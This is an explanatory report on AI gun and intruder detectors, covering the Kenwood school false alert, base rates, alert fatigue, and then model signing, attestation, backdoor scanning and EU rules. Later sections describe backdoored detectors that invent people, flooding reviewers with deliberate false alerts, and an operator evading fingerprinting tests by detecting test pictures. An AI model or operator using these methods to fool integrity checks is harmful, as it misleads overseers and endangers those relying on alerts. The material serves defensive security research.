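Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education found in a November 2025 report that 15 people had received the alert, five from the school system and ten from the police. The principal opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video, then paused the video and enlarged the image. The principal reported noticing the cancellation only after watching the video, trying to reach safety staff and hearing from the police that officers had cleared the grounds. The inspector general concluded that zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation, which arrived as another text message.

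A cancellation has to reach everyone who received the alert, so adding recipients increases the risk that someone will miss it and call the police. If each of 15 recipients independently had a hypothetical 1% chance of doing this, there would be a 14% chance that at least one of them would call. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app rather than text messages so that everyone sees an alert in the same format.

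Investigators also could not verify that principals had received the in-person training the district described, because nobody produced attendance logs. WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color* reports the finding that the district loses control of the notifications once the police are involved. Cancelling an alert in the school's system does not automatically recall a patrol car. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained administrators and its police partners that month.

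According to the report, the software reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag alone. The report found no racial bias because the software detects objects and does not use race. Allen's grandfather still believes that race played a part. Software that does not use race can still make more errors with some groups than others, and the published accounts of the report do not mention any comparison of error rates between groups.

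### The lawsuit

The four students, all Black, sued on 17 November 2026. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, its board of education, the principal and police officers. The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and an order stopping the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. No court has ruled on the claims.

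Some of the plaintiffs' allegations go beyond the inspector general's reported findings. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun*, the plaintiffs allege that the alert carried a 90% confidence rating, that the principal sent a screenshot to the resource officer, who forwarded it to the police, and that the principal and resource officer later exchanged laughing text messages about the incident. WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports that they also allege the responding officers had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns.

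The students' lawyer, Lon Engel, says that the principal "overrides the cancellation", while the inspector general says that the principal did not see it in time. The difference matters for prevention as well as blame, because a clearer message might have helped someone who missed the cancellation but would not have stopped someone who had read it and disagreed.

After the incident, Omnilert and the district's superintendent both said that the system had worked as designed. That fairly describes the first two minutes, when the software flagged a doubtful object and trained staff rejected it. In its response to the lawsuit, Omnilert apologised to the students and said that a cancelled alert "must stay canceled". Nothing at Kenwood ensured this, because the cancellation was a second text message that somebody had to notice, and the original alert could still lead to an armed police response.

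### What "under 1%" means

The inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Of the alerts forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required notifying the police. The 96% figure is a little less certain because it comes from Matthews, whose article Newsweek produced with the help of an AI assistant, while The Baltimore Banner also reports the second figure. If both figures are right, out of every 10,000 flagged objects, reviewers dismissed 9,600 and forwarded 400, of which fewer than 4 required notifying the police.

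The lawsuit interprets the second figure to mean that more than 99% of alerts were false positives. WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response* attributes this interpretation to the lawsuit, while The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips* presents it as the inspector general's own finding.

But the inspector general counted how often the police were needed, not how often the software was wrong. Matthews notes that some alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. An alert about a replica is false by a strict definition, but a school would probably want to know about it. Software that flagged a real pistol in a security guard's holster would be correct, even though no one needed to call the police. The share of forwarded alerts that were simply mistakes could still be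 very high, but it can't be calculated from the number that needed police.

The term "false positive rate" causes further confusion. In statistics it means the share of harmless cases that a test wrongly flags:

false positive rate = false alarms ÷ all harmless cases

The suit's 99% refers to the share of alerts that are false, which has a different denominator:

share of alerts that are false = false alarms ÷ all alerts

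A detector can have a tiny false positive rate and still produce alerts that are nearly all false, because guns are so rare. Engel told WMAR-2 News that there are 12 false positives a day in the county. If he meant forwarded alerts, and reviewers had already removed 96%, the software would be flagging about 300 objects a day. At 15 frames a second, 9,500 cameras produce about 12 billion frames a day, so the software would be flagging one object for every 41 million frames.

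### The arithmetic of rare events

Suppose that 9,500 cameras each raise one false alert a month, which is close to the rate that Engel's figure implies. That makes about 317 a day, or 114,000 a year. Suppose also that ten real guns appear on camera each year and that the software detects nine of them. The share of alerts that are real is

real ÷ (real + false) = 9 ÷ (9 + 114,000)

or about one in 12,700. If reviewers then remove 96% of the false alerts and none of the real ones, 4,560 false alerts remain, and about one forwarded alert in 500 is real. Improving the software so that it detected all ten guns would barely change either result. The only effective way to make an alert more believable is to reduce the number of false ones.

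A confidence score of 90% does not mean there is a 90% chance of a gun, because the score does not account for how rarely anyone brings a gun to the school.

Review is also difficult because so few alerts are real. In this example, a reviewer who cancelled every alert without looking would be right more than 99.99% of the time but would miss every gun. Reviewers have to stay attentive through thousands of pictures of phones, umbrellas and crisp packets to find one that shows a gun.

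The time this takes depends on how often each camera errs. The table assumes 30 seconds of review per alert.

| False alerts per camera | False alerts a day, 9,500 cameras | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 317 | 2.6 hours |
| One a week | 1,357 | 11 hours |
| One a day | 9,500 | 79 hours |

If each camera produced one false alert a day, the district would need ten people to review them, working eight-hour shifts with no breaks or other duties. That rate is only one false alert per 1.3 million frames, so a small change in a detector's behaviour can overwhelm the reviewers. In the earlier car-park example, lowering the threshold to 0.2 on 1,000 cameras would raise the review time from 17 hours a night to 1,000 hours.

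If an attacker made 1,000 cameras each raise one false alert at the same moment, ten reviewers would need 50 minutes to clear them, and a real alert in the middle of the queue would wait 25 minutes. Reviewing the highest-confidence alerts first might lengthen that wait, because the nonexistent people detected in Chan and colleagues' backdoor tests had an average confidence above 0.95. Software that checks alerts against other evidence could shorten the queue, but a person would still have to handle whatever it could not resolve.

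### When there are too many alerts

People who receive many useless alerts tend to check them less carefully or stop responding, which safety researchers call alert fatigue. The closest real example comes from automated licence plate readers, cameras that read passing plates and raise an alert if one matches a list of stolen or wanted vehicles.

Oakland's license plate readers, supplied by the American company Flock Safety, produced 1,099,837 alerts in 2025, according to a police report described in Carscoops' *Oakland Police Got So Many Stolen Car Flock Alerts* (2026). More than 620,000 of the alerts were for stolen plates. The police reportedly left notifications for stolen vehicles and plates switched off because they lacked the staff to respond. The department's annual report on the readers was on the agenda of the city's Privacy Advisory Commission for 4 June 2026 (*Meeting Agenda*,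 2026).

The total is about 3,000 alerts a day. At 30 seconds each, just looking at them would take 25 hours. Many were probably correct, though the Hungarian news site Origo calls them false alerts. Oakland has 293 of these cameras, and each one sends an alert when a listed car passes, so a single stolen car driven around the city for a week could produce dozens. The total therefore counts sightings and is a poor measure of how many cars were stolen or how often the cameras misread a plate.

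Repeated correct alerts can evidently overload a department just as false ones can. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026) found a smaller version of this problem, in which police cars with both roof-mounted and in-car readers raise two alerts for the same plate. Merging repeated sightings of a car into one alert would be an obvious improvement, provided that officers could still see its latest location.

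The Oakland case is evidence of overload rather than of tired reviewers, because the department cited a lack of staff and nobody measured how carefully officers checked the alerts. Overload might be just as useful to an attacker. Someone who wanted to enter a site unnoticed could cause false alerts for a few nights until the guards muted the camera. The owner might also raise the confidence threshold, which would make the system miss more real intruders.

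Gun-detection companies have a strong reason not to raise the threshold for an alert. Omnilert says its system sends anything that could be a firearm to reviewers because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome. A student injured in a fatal shooting at a Nashville high school in January 2025 has sued the company, alleging that its software failed to detect the gun. No court has decided the case.

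### When people trust an alert too much

Reviewers can also err by accepting the software's output, a tendency known as automation bias. A middle school in Oviedo, Florida, went into lockdown after a gun detector from ZeroEyes flagged a student's clarinet. The company's analysts are supposed to confirm each detection before notifying a school or the police, but Jacobs reports in *A Florida school went into lockdown after AI flagged a clarinet as a gun* that this check apparently failed. The principal warned parents about the dangers of pretending to have a weapon at school, which suggests the student may have been holding the clarinet like a rifle.

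Omnilert's reviewers made a similar decision at Kenwood when they forwarded the picture of Allen. Both pictures may have been ambiguous, and a reviewer who thinks a child might be holding a gun has good reason to forward the picture, so these cases don't prove that the reviewers deferred to the software. But people look at a picture differently when it is labelled as a possible gun, and the next person also knows that a reviewer has already approved it. A second review can work, as it did when the district's staff rejected the picture from Kenwood.

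The data on license plate readers are better. Police in Roseville, California, examined 1,427 alerts for stolen cars and felonies from 2023 and 2024 and found that Flock's software had misread the plate in 71% of them, according to Davis Vanguard's *Roseville Police Find Flock Cameras Misread 71% of License Plate Alerts* (2026), citing Business Insider. Flock blames the errors on older hardware and on cameras that the city placed higher and farther away than the company recommends. It says its cameras read more than 96% of characters correctly in optimal conditions.

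At 96% accuracy per character, the chance of reading all seven characters on a typical California plate correctly is 0.96⁷, or about 75%, if the errors are independent. Most misread plates match nothing on the list and cause no alert. But listed cars are rare, so the few misreadings that do match can outnumber the correct alerts. The 71%, like the figure in the Kenwood lawsuit, is a share of alerts, not of all plates scanned.

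Roseville requires officers to verify each alert before acting, and its police said they knew of no wrongful stop or arrest resulting from the errors. Comparing a photograph of a plate with the number in the alert is easy and has a definite answer, but deciding whether a blurred object in someone's hand is a gun is much harder. Roseville's software also read a 9 as an 8 on one man's plate at least six times, and it continued after he removed the plate's cover. An officer who saw the fifth alert might take the first four as confirmation, although they were all the same mistake.

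Verification can also miss errors that the picture doesn't show. In Los Angeles, officers confirmed 161 alerts from in-car readers in August and September 2025 as accurate matches, but further investigation showed that the vehicles had not been stolen. Over the same two months, 337 alerts led to the recovery of stolen vehicles, so there was about one such error for every two recoveries. Nine alerts led to pursuits. The inspector general warned that the department does not fully or accurately record what officers do after an alert, so these counts are probably incomplete.

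### From accidents to deliberate false alerts

None of the false alerts described above is known to have been deliberate. They are evidence of how much harm a false alert can do and how it gets past the people meant to stop it, but they can't be used to estimate how often someone will cause one on purpose. A deliberate false alert could also easily be recorded as an ordinary mistake. At Kenwood, the picture could explain the alert innocently, and the reported findings concern Allen's hand, the text messages and the training. If someone had tampered with the detector so that it flagged the same picture, the reviewers, the principal and the police would have seen what they saw that evening.

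Human review should work fairly well against some of the attacks in the earlier sections. If a backdoor made a detector report a gun in an empty corridor, a reviewer who opened the picture would probably cancel the alert. A toy gun or a realistic poster would be more likely to get past review, because the reviewer would see something that looked like a gun. A forged alert from a device that keeps no pictures, like the Austrian prototype, would leave the reviewer with nothing to look at. Review also helps only if everyone who received the alert learns that it was cancelled.

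People can already send armed police to a school by making a hoax phone call, a practice known as swatting, which requires no knowledge of cameras. For a single incident, phoning is probably easier. But a false camera alert comes from the school's own system, gives a precise location and leaves no caller to trace. Someone who controlled many cameras could also repeat the false alerts every night, with almost no extra effort, until the staff stopped checking them.

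## Proving which model a camera is running

An alert may not show whether someone has tampered with the detector, but the owner can check whether the camera is running the files the vendor approved. The check takes several steps, and a camera can pass most of them while running an altered model.

### Hashes and signatures

The vendor computes a hash of the model file, a short number that depends on every bit in it. SHA-512, a common method, turns a file of any size into 512 bits. Changing one bit of the file changes about half of those bits, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. The vendor then combines the hash with a private key, a secret number, to produce a signature. The camera holds a matching public key that can check signatures but can't create them. It computes the hash of the file it receives and accepts the file only if the signature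 is valid for that hash.

Axis signs apps that run on its cameras, and an app's package can include a detection model. According to its *ACAP application signing*, Axis uses SHA-512 and a 4096-bit key, and keeps the private key in a special hardware module in its data centre. The signature identifies the app's supplier and shows that nobody has changed the package since it was signed, but it doesn't show whether the model is sound. Developers outside Axis's partner programme can sign an app online with an ordinary Axis account, and the published steps don't include any test of what the app detects.

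Signing also doesn't keep the model secret. Axis' *Security* warns developers that others can inspect and reverse-engineer an app, so an attacker could still study the model to compute an adversarial patch.

### Secure boot, protected keys and old versions

A signature check is useless if an intruder can alter the program that performs it. Secure boot addresses this by starting from code that nobody can rewrite. The white paper *Axis Edge Vault* (Axis, 2026) describes how Axis cameras do this. Code in the chip's permanent memory checks the bootloader, a small program that starts the operating system. Each part then checks the next, including the core of the operating system and finally the root file system, which holds the system's other programs. If a signature is wrong, the camera doesn't start.

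The camera also has its own private keys, which it uses, for example, to prove its identity on the network. Axis keeps these in a separate security chip or a protected area of the main processor, and they stay there even while in use. An intruder who takes over the camera therefore can't copy a key and impersonate the camera from somewhere else. The intruder could presumably still make the hardware sign false data while they controlled the camera.

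A signature doesn't expire when the vendor releases a better version. If a camera's detector is in its 38th revision, the 37 older files may all have valid signatures, including any with a known flaw. Rollback protection prevents an intruder from reinstalling one of them. The vendor numbers each release, and the camera records the highest number it has accepted, using memory that can only count upwards, and refuses anything lower. If an update turns out to be bad, the vendor has to release the old model again under a new number. Axis's white paper describes the signature check on updates but doesn't mention a version check, though its cameras may still have one.

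### Where the chain breaks

Secure boot checks only the files in its chain. Wyze's cameras downloaded their detector and its plain-text settings separately from the firmware, so even a perfect firmware check would not have verified either. Axis similarly acknowledges that secure boot does not protect a camera's configuration.

| Part of an Axis camera | Protection that Axis documents | What it leaves open |
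|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Signature check at every start | Flaws in the approved software |
| App, including any model | Signature check at installation | Changes after installation |
| Settings | Encryption while the camera is off | Changes made while it is running |
| Video leaving the camera | Signature on each group of frames | What was in front of the lens |

The encryption stops a thief who removes the memory chip from reading or editing the settings elsewhere. It doesn't stop someone with an administrator's password, because the camera decrypts the files when it starts.

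The app check has also been optional. Axis' *Accept or deny unsigned ACAP applications* explains that on older versions of the system, an unsigned app stays installed after the owner switches the camera to signed apps only. Version 13.0 requires a signature on every app. Axis allows an exception for developers, but ties it to one camera and one developer, and the camera deletes the unsigned apps when the exception ends. Before upgrading, owners must reinstall any app that dates from before version 12.8, so cameras that nobody maintains may stay on the old rules for years.

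A vendor could sign a list of hashes for the firmware, model and class names, and have the camera check all three each time it loads the detector. Confidence thresholds and zones are harder to verify because owners need to change them, so the vendor can't sign them in advance. The owner's management software could instead record the approved values and compare them with the camera's every night. This would catch even a change in threshold from 0.5 to 0.4.

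### Attestation

All of these checks happen inside the camera, and the owner may want evidence of the result. Attestation is a statement, signed by a device's hardware, about the software the device has loaded. The owner's server sends the camera a new random number. A protected part of the chip hashes the software and signs the hash together with that number. The server checks the signature and looks up the hash in a list of approved versions. The random number prevents an intruder who has tampered with the camera from replaying an earlier statement.

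Chips often combine the hashes of several files in one running value R:

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(file))

H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. Each program adds the hash of the next program to R before starting it. Software can add to R but can't reset it without restarting the camera, so a malicious program can't erase the record of its own loading. But if no program adds the model file's hash, R will have the expected value whatever model the camera runs.

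Attestation also doesn't show what happens after loading. *VECODI* (Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from proof of execution, which shows that a particular program ran to the end and produced a particular result. The system runs on a microcontroller, a very small processor for cheap devices. Protected code takes a picture directly from the camera interface and runs the model with interruptions switched off. The hardware then signs a statement that covers the program, the model's identity, a counter and the result.

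Checking the statement doesn't require the picture. This could help a system that keeps no images, like the Austrian prototype, because a message with a valid proof must have come from the approved model, not an intruder. The operator still couldn't tell whether the model was right about the person.

### The cost of protected execution

Kiri and colleagues rely on TrustZone, a feature of many Arm processors that divides a chip into a secure part and a normal part. Software in the normal part can't read or change the secure part's memory. The researchers shield a piece of ordinary memory while the model runs, which needs only 1,523 lines of secure code. Running the whole detector in the secure part would be the simplest arrangement, but it would put about 34,900 lines of code there, where any bug could expose the keys. The secure part of their board is also too small, with only 64 kilobytes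 of memory, while even their tiny image classifier needs 76 kilobytes.

The shielding added 0.83 milliseconds to a run of 1,161 milliseconds, or 0.07%. That figure leaves out the 230 milliseconds spent signing the proof, because the comparison system also signs its results. Compared with a device that signs nothing, the extra time is about 20%. In a test with camera pictures, the board took 1.4 seconds per picture. It also blocked attempts to read the protected memory and to replay an old request, although the researchers tried each kind of attack only once. They don't require the system to withstand physical attacks or deliberately induced hardware faults.

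These results show that the method works on very cheap hardware, but a surveillance detector is far larger than the model tested. The 21-megabyte model mentioned earlier is about 275 times as large. Larger Arm chips can protect larger models, with overhead that varies by stage. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) ran models in a protected virtual machine and measured a total overhead of 17% to 22%. The overhead was 16% to 41% for loading the model and 44% to 100% for reading the input. A camera loads its model once but reads a new picture for every frame, so input overhead would matter more than it does for an app that answers an occasional question.

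The accelerator chip is a bigger problem, because the protected area often can't use it safely. *TEE-X* (2026), a system for large vision models, runs them on a single core of the main processor because using the graphics chip could expose the weights. It recovers some speed by doing several multiplications at once. Without its accelerator, a detector might be too slow to be useful. On the Austrian prototype, moving the detector to the main processor would cut the rate from 15 frames a second to one every two seconds, not counting any further slowdown from the protection itself.

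Protection can also cover the accelerator. *TZ-LLM* (2025) lets protected and ordinary programs take turns using a small board's accelerator, rated at up to 6 TOPS. Its tests used language models with 1.1 to 8 billion parameters, so they don't show how fast a detector would run. An owner whose vendor advertises "protected AI" should ask whether the protection covers the accelerator and its memory, or only the model file in storage.

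### Checking the weights while the model runs

The camera can detect bits that flip in memory after the model loads by recomputing a checksum of the weights at intervals and comparing it with a stored value. A standard 32-bit checksum detects any single flipped bit and misses a random larger change about once in 4.3 billion cases. Most of the time the check takes is spent reading the weights, which would take 42 milliseconds for 21 megabytes at an assumed 500 megabytes a second.

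The interval between checks matters more than the checksum's accuracy. If the Austrian prototype ran this check once a minute, a fault could affect up to 912 frames before the check detected it, far more than an alert requires. The check would therefore shorten an episode of false alerts but not prevent it. It also has to cover the copy of the model that the accelerator uses, which may be in different memory. An intruder with full control of the camera could change the stored value or switch the check off.

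A tester can also send the model pictures and see whether it still gives the right answers. Most pictures are poor for this, because a small change in the weights rarely alters the result. *VerIDeep* (2018) introduced "sensitive samples", pictures computed so that it will. If f is the model's output for a picture v, and a tamperer changes the weights θ by a small amount δ, then

change in output ≈ (∂f/∂θ) × δ

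The tester can't know δ, the change to the weights, but can adjust the test picture v to make ∂f/∂θ, the output's sensitivity to the weights, as large as possible. The picture must still look natural so that whoever runs the altered model doesn't recognise the test. The tester records the original model's outputs and later compares them with those of the model in service.

*PublicCheck* (2022) uses a variant of this idea that doesn't require knowledge of the model's weights. With one test picture, it detected each of three kinds of attack at least 88% of the time on a data set with 100 classes and at least 76% of the time on one with 10. For compressed models, the detection rate was over 90% with 100 classes and 57% with 10. If misses were independent from picture to picture, using five pictures would raise the 57% to 98.5%, and would take a third of a second on the Austrian prototype.

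The compression results pose a problem for cameras, which normally run compressed models. If a tester records the reference answers from the original 32-bit model, every untampered camera might trigger a warning. The reference answers should come from the final compressed model file, running on the same kind of chip as the camera's.

These tests don't normally cover the settings, but a tester could add a picture that the detector scores at 0.45. A camera with the correct threshold of 0.5 should ignore it, so an alert would mean the threshold is wrong.

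### Recognising the test

A dishonest operator could keep a copy of the original model, use it to answer the test pictures, and use the altered model for everything else. Hoque, Riya and colleagues (2026), in *The Fingerprinting Paradox*, show that the pictures' sensitivity helps the operator do this. Suppose that a random modification changes the model's answer for a share F of test pictures and a share G of ordinary ones. The operator makes one modified copy and treats any picture on which the two models disagree as a test. This catches a share F of the tests and wrongly flags a share G of ordinary pictures, so its accuracy, with both groups weighted equally, is

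½ × (F + 1 − G) = (1 + Δ) / 2, where Δ = F − G

Tests that are better at exposing changes to a model have a larger Δ and are easier for the operator to spot. The researchers estimated Δ for PublicCheck and four other successors to sensitive samples, using 270 modified models that included backdoors, flipped bits and quantization. Δ ranged from 0.059 to 0.423, which guarantees the operator an accuracy of 53% to 71%, compared with 50% from guessing.

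The operator can recognise test pictures much better by training a classifier on other signs, such as unusual patterns in the model's outputs. When the operator knew which method the tester was using, these classifiers recognised between 96.1% and 100% of test pictures on average, and wrongly flagged at most 4.8% of ordinary ones. All five methods then needed more pictures than testing with ordinary photographs, which defeats their purpose. The classifiers did worse against a method they had not seen in training, and recognised only 54.4% of PublicCheck's pictures. Hoque and colleagues also tried to design tests that were harder to recognise, but these were barely more efficient than ordinary photographs.

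Their experiments concern image classifiers on someone else's servers. On a camera, an intruder might not need a classifier to tell test pictures from real ones, because the test pictures would probably arrive over the network while real ones come from the sensor. Holding a printed test picture in front of the lens would avoid this, but the print would lose much of the fine detail that makes the test sensitive to changes in the model. These tests are still useful against memory faults, mistaken updates and attackers who can flip bits but can't filter the camera's inputs. If an attacker fully controls the device, passing the tests is only weak evidence that the model is unchanged.

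### What signed video proves

A camera can also sign the video itself. As Axis describes its open-source system, the camera hashes each frame and combines the hashes from a group of successive frames with details such as its serial number and software version. It signs the result with a key that only that camera has. Each signature also covers the first frame of the next group, so a viewer can detect whether frames have been cut or reordered. The stream also includes a statement, typically once an hour, showing that the key is held in that camera's hardware.

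A valid signature shows that the frames left a particular camera in their present form. Checking signatures would reveal whether someone had pasted an intruder into a recording or replaced the stream with footage from elsewhere. Old footage replayed from the same camera would still pass unless the viewer also checked when it was recorded, because its signatures remain valid.

The signature doesn't prove that the scene was real. A camera pointed at a poster or projection of a person would produce a validly signed picture of it. If a backdoor in the image processor added a person before signing, the camera would sign that too. The details that Axis lists don't include the detector's boxes, labels or scores, so the signature also doesn't prove that a detection came from the approved model. At Kenwood, signed video would have confirmed that Taki Allen was holding something outside the school,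 but not what it was.

### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

Much of this protection has been voluntary, but the Cyber Resilience Act will require some of it for connected products sold in the EU. Annex I of the Act (Official Journal of the European Union, 2024) requires manufacturers to protect the integrity of data, commands, programs and configuration against changes the user has not authorised, and to report corruption. Configuration is important here because it includes the thresholds and class names that secure boot leaves out.

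The main obligations of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act apply from 11 December 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026). The duty to report has applied since 11 September 2026, including for products already on the market. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, a manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is exploiting a flaw or that a severe incident has affected a product's security, and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due 14 days after a fix is available for a flaw, or within a month for an incident. Fines for failing to report can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Mondaq's *EU Cyber Resilience Act's New Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements*.

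Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* explains that software from the same manufacturer counts as part of the product even if the user downloads it separately, so a maker that delivered a detection model the way Wyze did would have to treat it as part of the camera. Mondaq's *Ready, respond, report* gives an attack on the channel for security updates as an example of a severe incident. A flaw that nobody has exploited maliciously doesn't trigger the reporting duty, so a maker would not have to report one just because researchers like HiddenLayer's had discovered it.

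*Important Products with Digital Elements* (2025), a regulation in the Official Journal of the European Union, classes home security cameras as "important" products. The category covers products that protect consumers in a residential setting and doesn't mention professional cameras. A camera over a school entrance may therefore face a lighter assessment than one over a home's front door, although the basic requirements apply to both. Under one of the Act's assessment procedures (EUR-Lex), an outside body examines the design documents and specimens of critical parts. The manufacturer must tell that body about later changes that could affect compliance. A vendor that releases a new version of its detector every seven weeks will need to know whether each one counts as such a change.

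### A signed model can still have a backdoor

All these methods compare the camera's software with something the vendor approved, so none of them can reveal a backdoor planted before approval. Even sensitive samples will not detect it, because the reference answers come from the same compromised model. Kiri and colleagues assume that the model's supplier is trustworthy, and point out that a supplier who can choose the model has nothing to gain from forging its results.

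The Act's integrity rule has a similar limit. It concerns changes that the user has not authorised, and an owner who installs a vendor's official update has authorised everything in it, including any backdoor. Other duties, such as the manufacturer's risk assessment, might cover the problem, but only if somebody looks for it.

If 1,000 cameras had the same backdoored model, attestation would confirm that every one was running it. Once someone discovers the backdoor, the owner can use the model's hash to find all the affected cameras and check that each has received the replacement. Until then, a perfect attestation record could make a false alert more convincing.

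## Searching for backdoors and screening inputs

To find a backdoor planted before the vendor signed the model, the owner has to examine the model itself. Before installation, a scanner can search the model for a pattern that works like a trigger. Once the camera is in use, other software can check its pictures or detections for signs of a trigger. Both approaches catch most of the backdoors in published tests on object detectors, but they do much worse when the attacker has prepared for them.

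### Reconstructing the trigger

The owner doesn't know what the trigger looks like but can try to compute it, a method called trigger inversion. The scanner adjusts a pattern on a few clean pictures to raise the model's score for one class, which is almost the same calculation that produces an adversarial patch. It should succeed more easily on a backdoored model, because training has already made that model respond to a small pattern.

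The search takes much longer for a detector than for an image classifier. A trigger may make the detector label objects of one class as another, and COCO's 80 classes form 6,320 ordered pairs. At 30 seconds a pair, the search would take about 53 hours. The detector also proposes thousands of boxes in each picture, and it isn't known which of them the trigger would affect.

ODSCAN (2024), a scanner from a team led by Purdue University, shortens the search. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The scanner first uses a few clean pictures to pick out the pairs of classes most likely to be involved in an attack. It then pastes a pattern on or near the objects and tries to raise the target class's score in every box at once. After a few rounds, it continues with only the boxes whose scores stand out. The scanner can change the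 pattern's shape, but the pattern must be a polygon. This rules out changes spread across the whole picture, which an attacker would find hard to create in a real scene.

ODSCAN then has to determine whether the pattern is a trigger, since clean models also have adversarial patches that work more than half the time. A reconstructed trigger is often a rough copy of the real one and may work just 50% to 70% of the time. The success rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish a trigger from an adversarial patch, so ODSCAN also uses the model's confidence in the affected boxes.

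### The TrojAI competitions

Reese and colleagues wrote the final report of TrojAI, a programme the research agency of the US intelligence services started in 2020. Teams submitted scanners, and the US standards agency NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen, about half of which had backdoors. Two rounds covered object detectors. In the first, a scanner had ten minutes per model. Older scanners designed for classifiers took 50 hours on average, while ODSCAN took a few hundred seconds.

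The usual score in these rounds was the AUC, the chance that a scanner scores a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. The Purdue team's best scores were 0.96 in the August 2022 round and 0.93 in the harder February 2023 round. Across 594 models from both rounds, ODSCAN was right 94% of the time, compared with 61% for six scanners adapted from image classification.

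These are good results, but they don't show how well a scanner would find a backdoor that makes a detector report people who aren't there. NIST's *object detection feb2023*, a description of the second round, lists triggers that relabel, hide, move or add boxes, and the published score combines all of them. An object generation trigger also works on empty background, whereas ODSCAN's search starts from existing objects. None of the three detector designs in the second round was a YOLO model.

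The share of backdoored models in the tests also makes the scanner's accuracy look more useful than it would be to a buyer. Suppose one commercial model in 1,000 has a backdoor and the scanner is right 94% of the time about both clean and backdoored models. It would then flag about 61 models in every 1,000, and on average only one of those would have a backdoor. The buyer could investigate by pasting the reconstructed pattern into new pictures, but the result might still be ambiguous. TrojAI's researchers found that false positives were a major problem throughout the programme, partly because models pick up misleading shortcuts from ordinary training data. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans". The origin of such a weakness may not matter much to someone running a camera, because if a striped bag reliably makes the detector report a gun, the model needs replacing even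 if nobody planned it.

### Who can run the scanner

Trigger inversion calculates how small changes to the pattern affect the model's output, which requires access to the weights. A buyer who receives a compiled file for a camera chip usually can't do this. The vendor or an independent laboratory could scan the model before it is compiled, but would then miss a backdoor that only becomes active after compression. To look for one, they would have to simulate the chip's rounding during the scan. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) states that ODSCAN needs training data, although Reese and colleagues mention only a few clean images.

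TrojAI teams also looked for backdoors by checking the weights for statistical anomalies, without running any images through the model. This is much faster and works best on small models, which suits cameras. But it needs a reference set of similar models, which a vendor is far more likely to have than a school or a shop.

Finding a backdoor doesn't provide a safe way to remove it. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because repairs can weaken a backdoor without eliminating it and may damage the model's normal performance. The safest response is to replace the model with one trained using data and code the vendor trusts.

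### Counting the detector's raw predictions

In an attack called Detector Collapse, a trigger placed anywhere in the picture disrupts detections across the whole scene and can fill it with nonexistent objects. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* that ODSCAN fails on attacks of this kind because it relies on the assumption that a trigger acts locally and turns one particular class into another.

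They propose a simpler test called DistScan, which counts the classes of the boxes that a detector proposes before it removes overlaps. In a clean model, the proportions roughly match those in the training data. If 30% of the labelled objects were people, about 30% of the proposed boxes should be too. Planting a backdoor disturbs these proportions even in pictures without the trigger. DistScan measures the mismatch with the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

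JS(B, R) = ½ KL(B, M) + ½ KL(R, M), where M = ½ (B + R) and KL(B, M) = Σ B_i log(B_i / M_i)

B is the list of class proportions in the model's boxes, R is the same list for the training data, and i indexes the classes. The result is zero when the two lists are identical and rises as they diverge. DistScan flags the model if the result exceeds a set limit.

In tests on 288 YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN models, DistScan averaged 96.99% accuracy, about 27 percentage points better than the best alternative. This figure is somewhat inflated because Wang and colleagues chose the limit that gave the highest accuracy on the same models. They also kept only backdoored models whose mAP fell below 5% when the trigger was present, so the test covered only very destructive attacks.

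A backdoor that adds a single person would probably change the proportions much less. Chan and colleagues added one false person to each of a tenth of their training pictures. COCO's pictures contain about seven labelled objects each, so this would increase the total by only about 1.4%.

DistScan has a practical advantage for cameras because it needs the raw boxes but not the weights. An owner could in principle use it to check the compiled file on the camera's own chip, if the software gives access to those boxes. But the owner would also need the class counts from the training data, and a dishonest supplier could adjust those to match the model.

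### Blending a suspicious detection with other objects

Software that screens detections while the camera is running only has to check whether a particular detection depends on a trigger, without searching for every possible trigger. Detector Cleanse, which Chan and colleagues published in 2022 alongside their attacks, does this by blending each detected object with parts of other pictures. Blending a real person with a car or a dog should make the model's classification less confident. A trigger tends to dominate the blended image, so the model still reports a person with high confidence.

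Detector Cleanse measures the model's uncertainty with the same entropy formula that Chandrashekar and Sajjanar applied to frames, but uses class probabilities instead of brightness levels. If the model gives "person" 80% and "car" 20%, the entropy is 0.50 with natural logarithms. At 97% and 3%, it is 0.13. Detector Cleanse averages the entropy over 100 blends and flags the picture if the average for any box is too far from normal. In one version of the test, the normal range was 0.21 to 0.81. An object generation trigger usually pushes the entropy below the range, while a trigger that hides people can push it above.

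Chan and colleagues tested the method on 500 clean and 500 triggered pictures with Faster R-CNN. With that range, they report 91.0% accuracy for object generation, with 4.1% of triggered pictures missed and 4.9% of clean ones wrongly flagged. These three figures add up to 100%, which, with equal numbers of clean and triggered pictures, is possible only if both error rates are shares of all 1,000 pictures. The method would then have missed about 8% of the triggered pictures and wrongly flagged about 10% of the clean ones.

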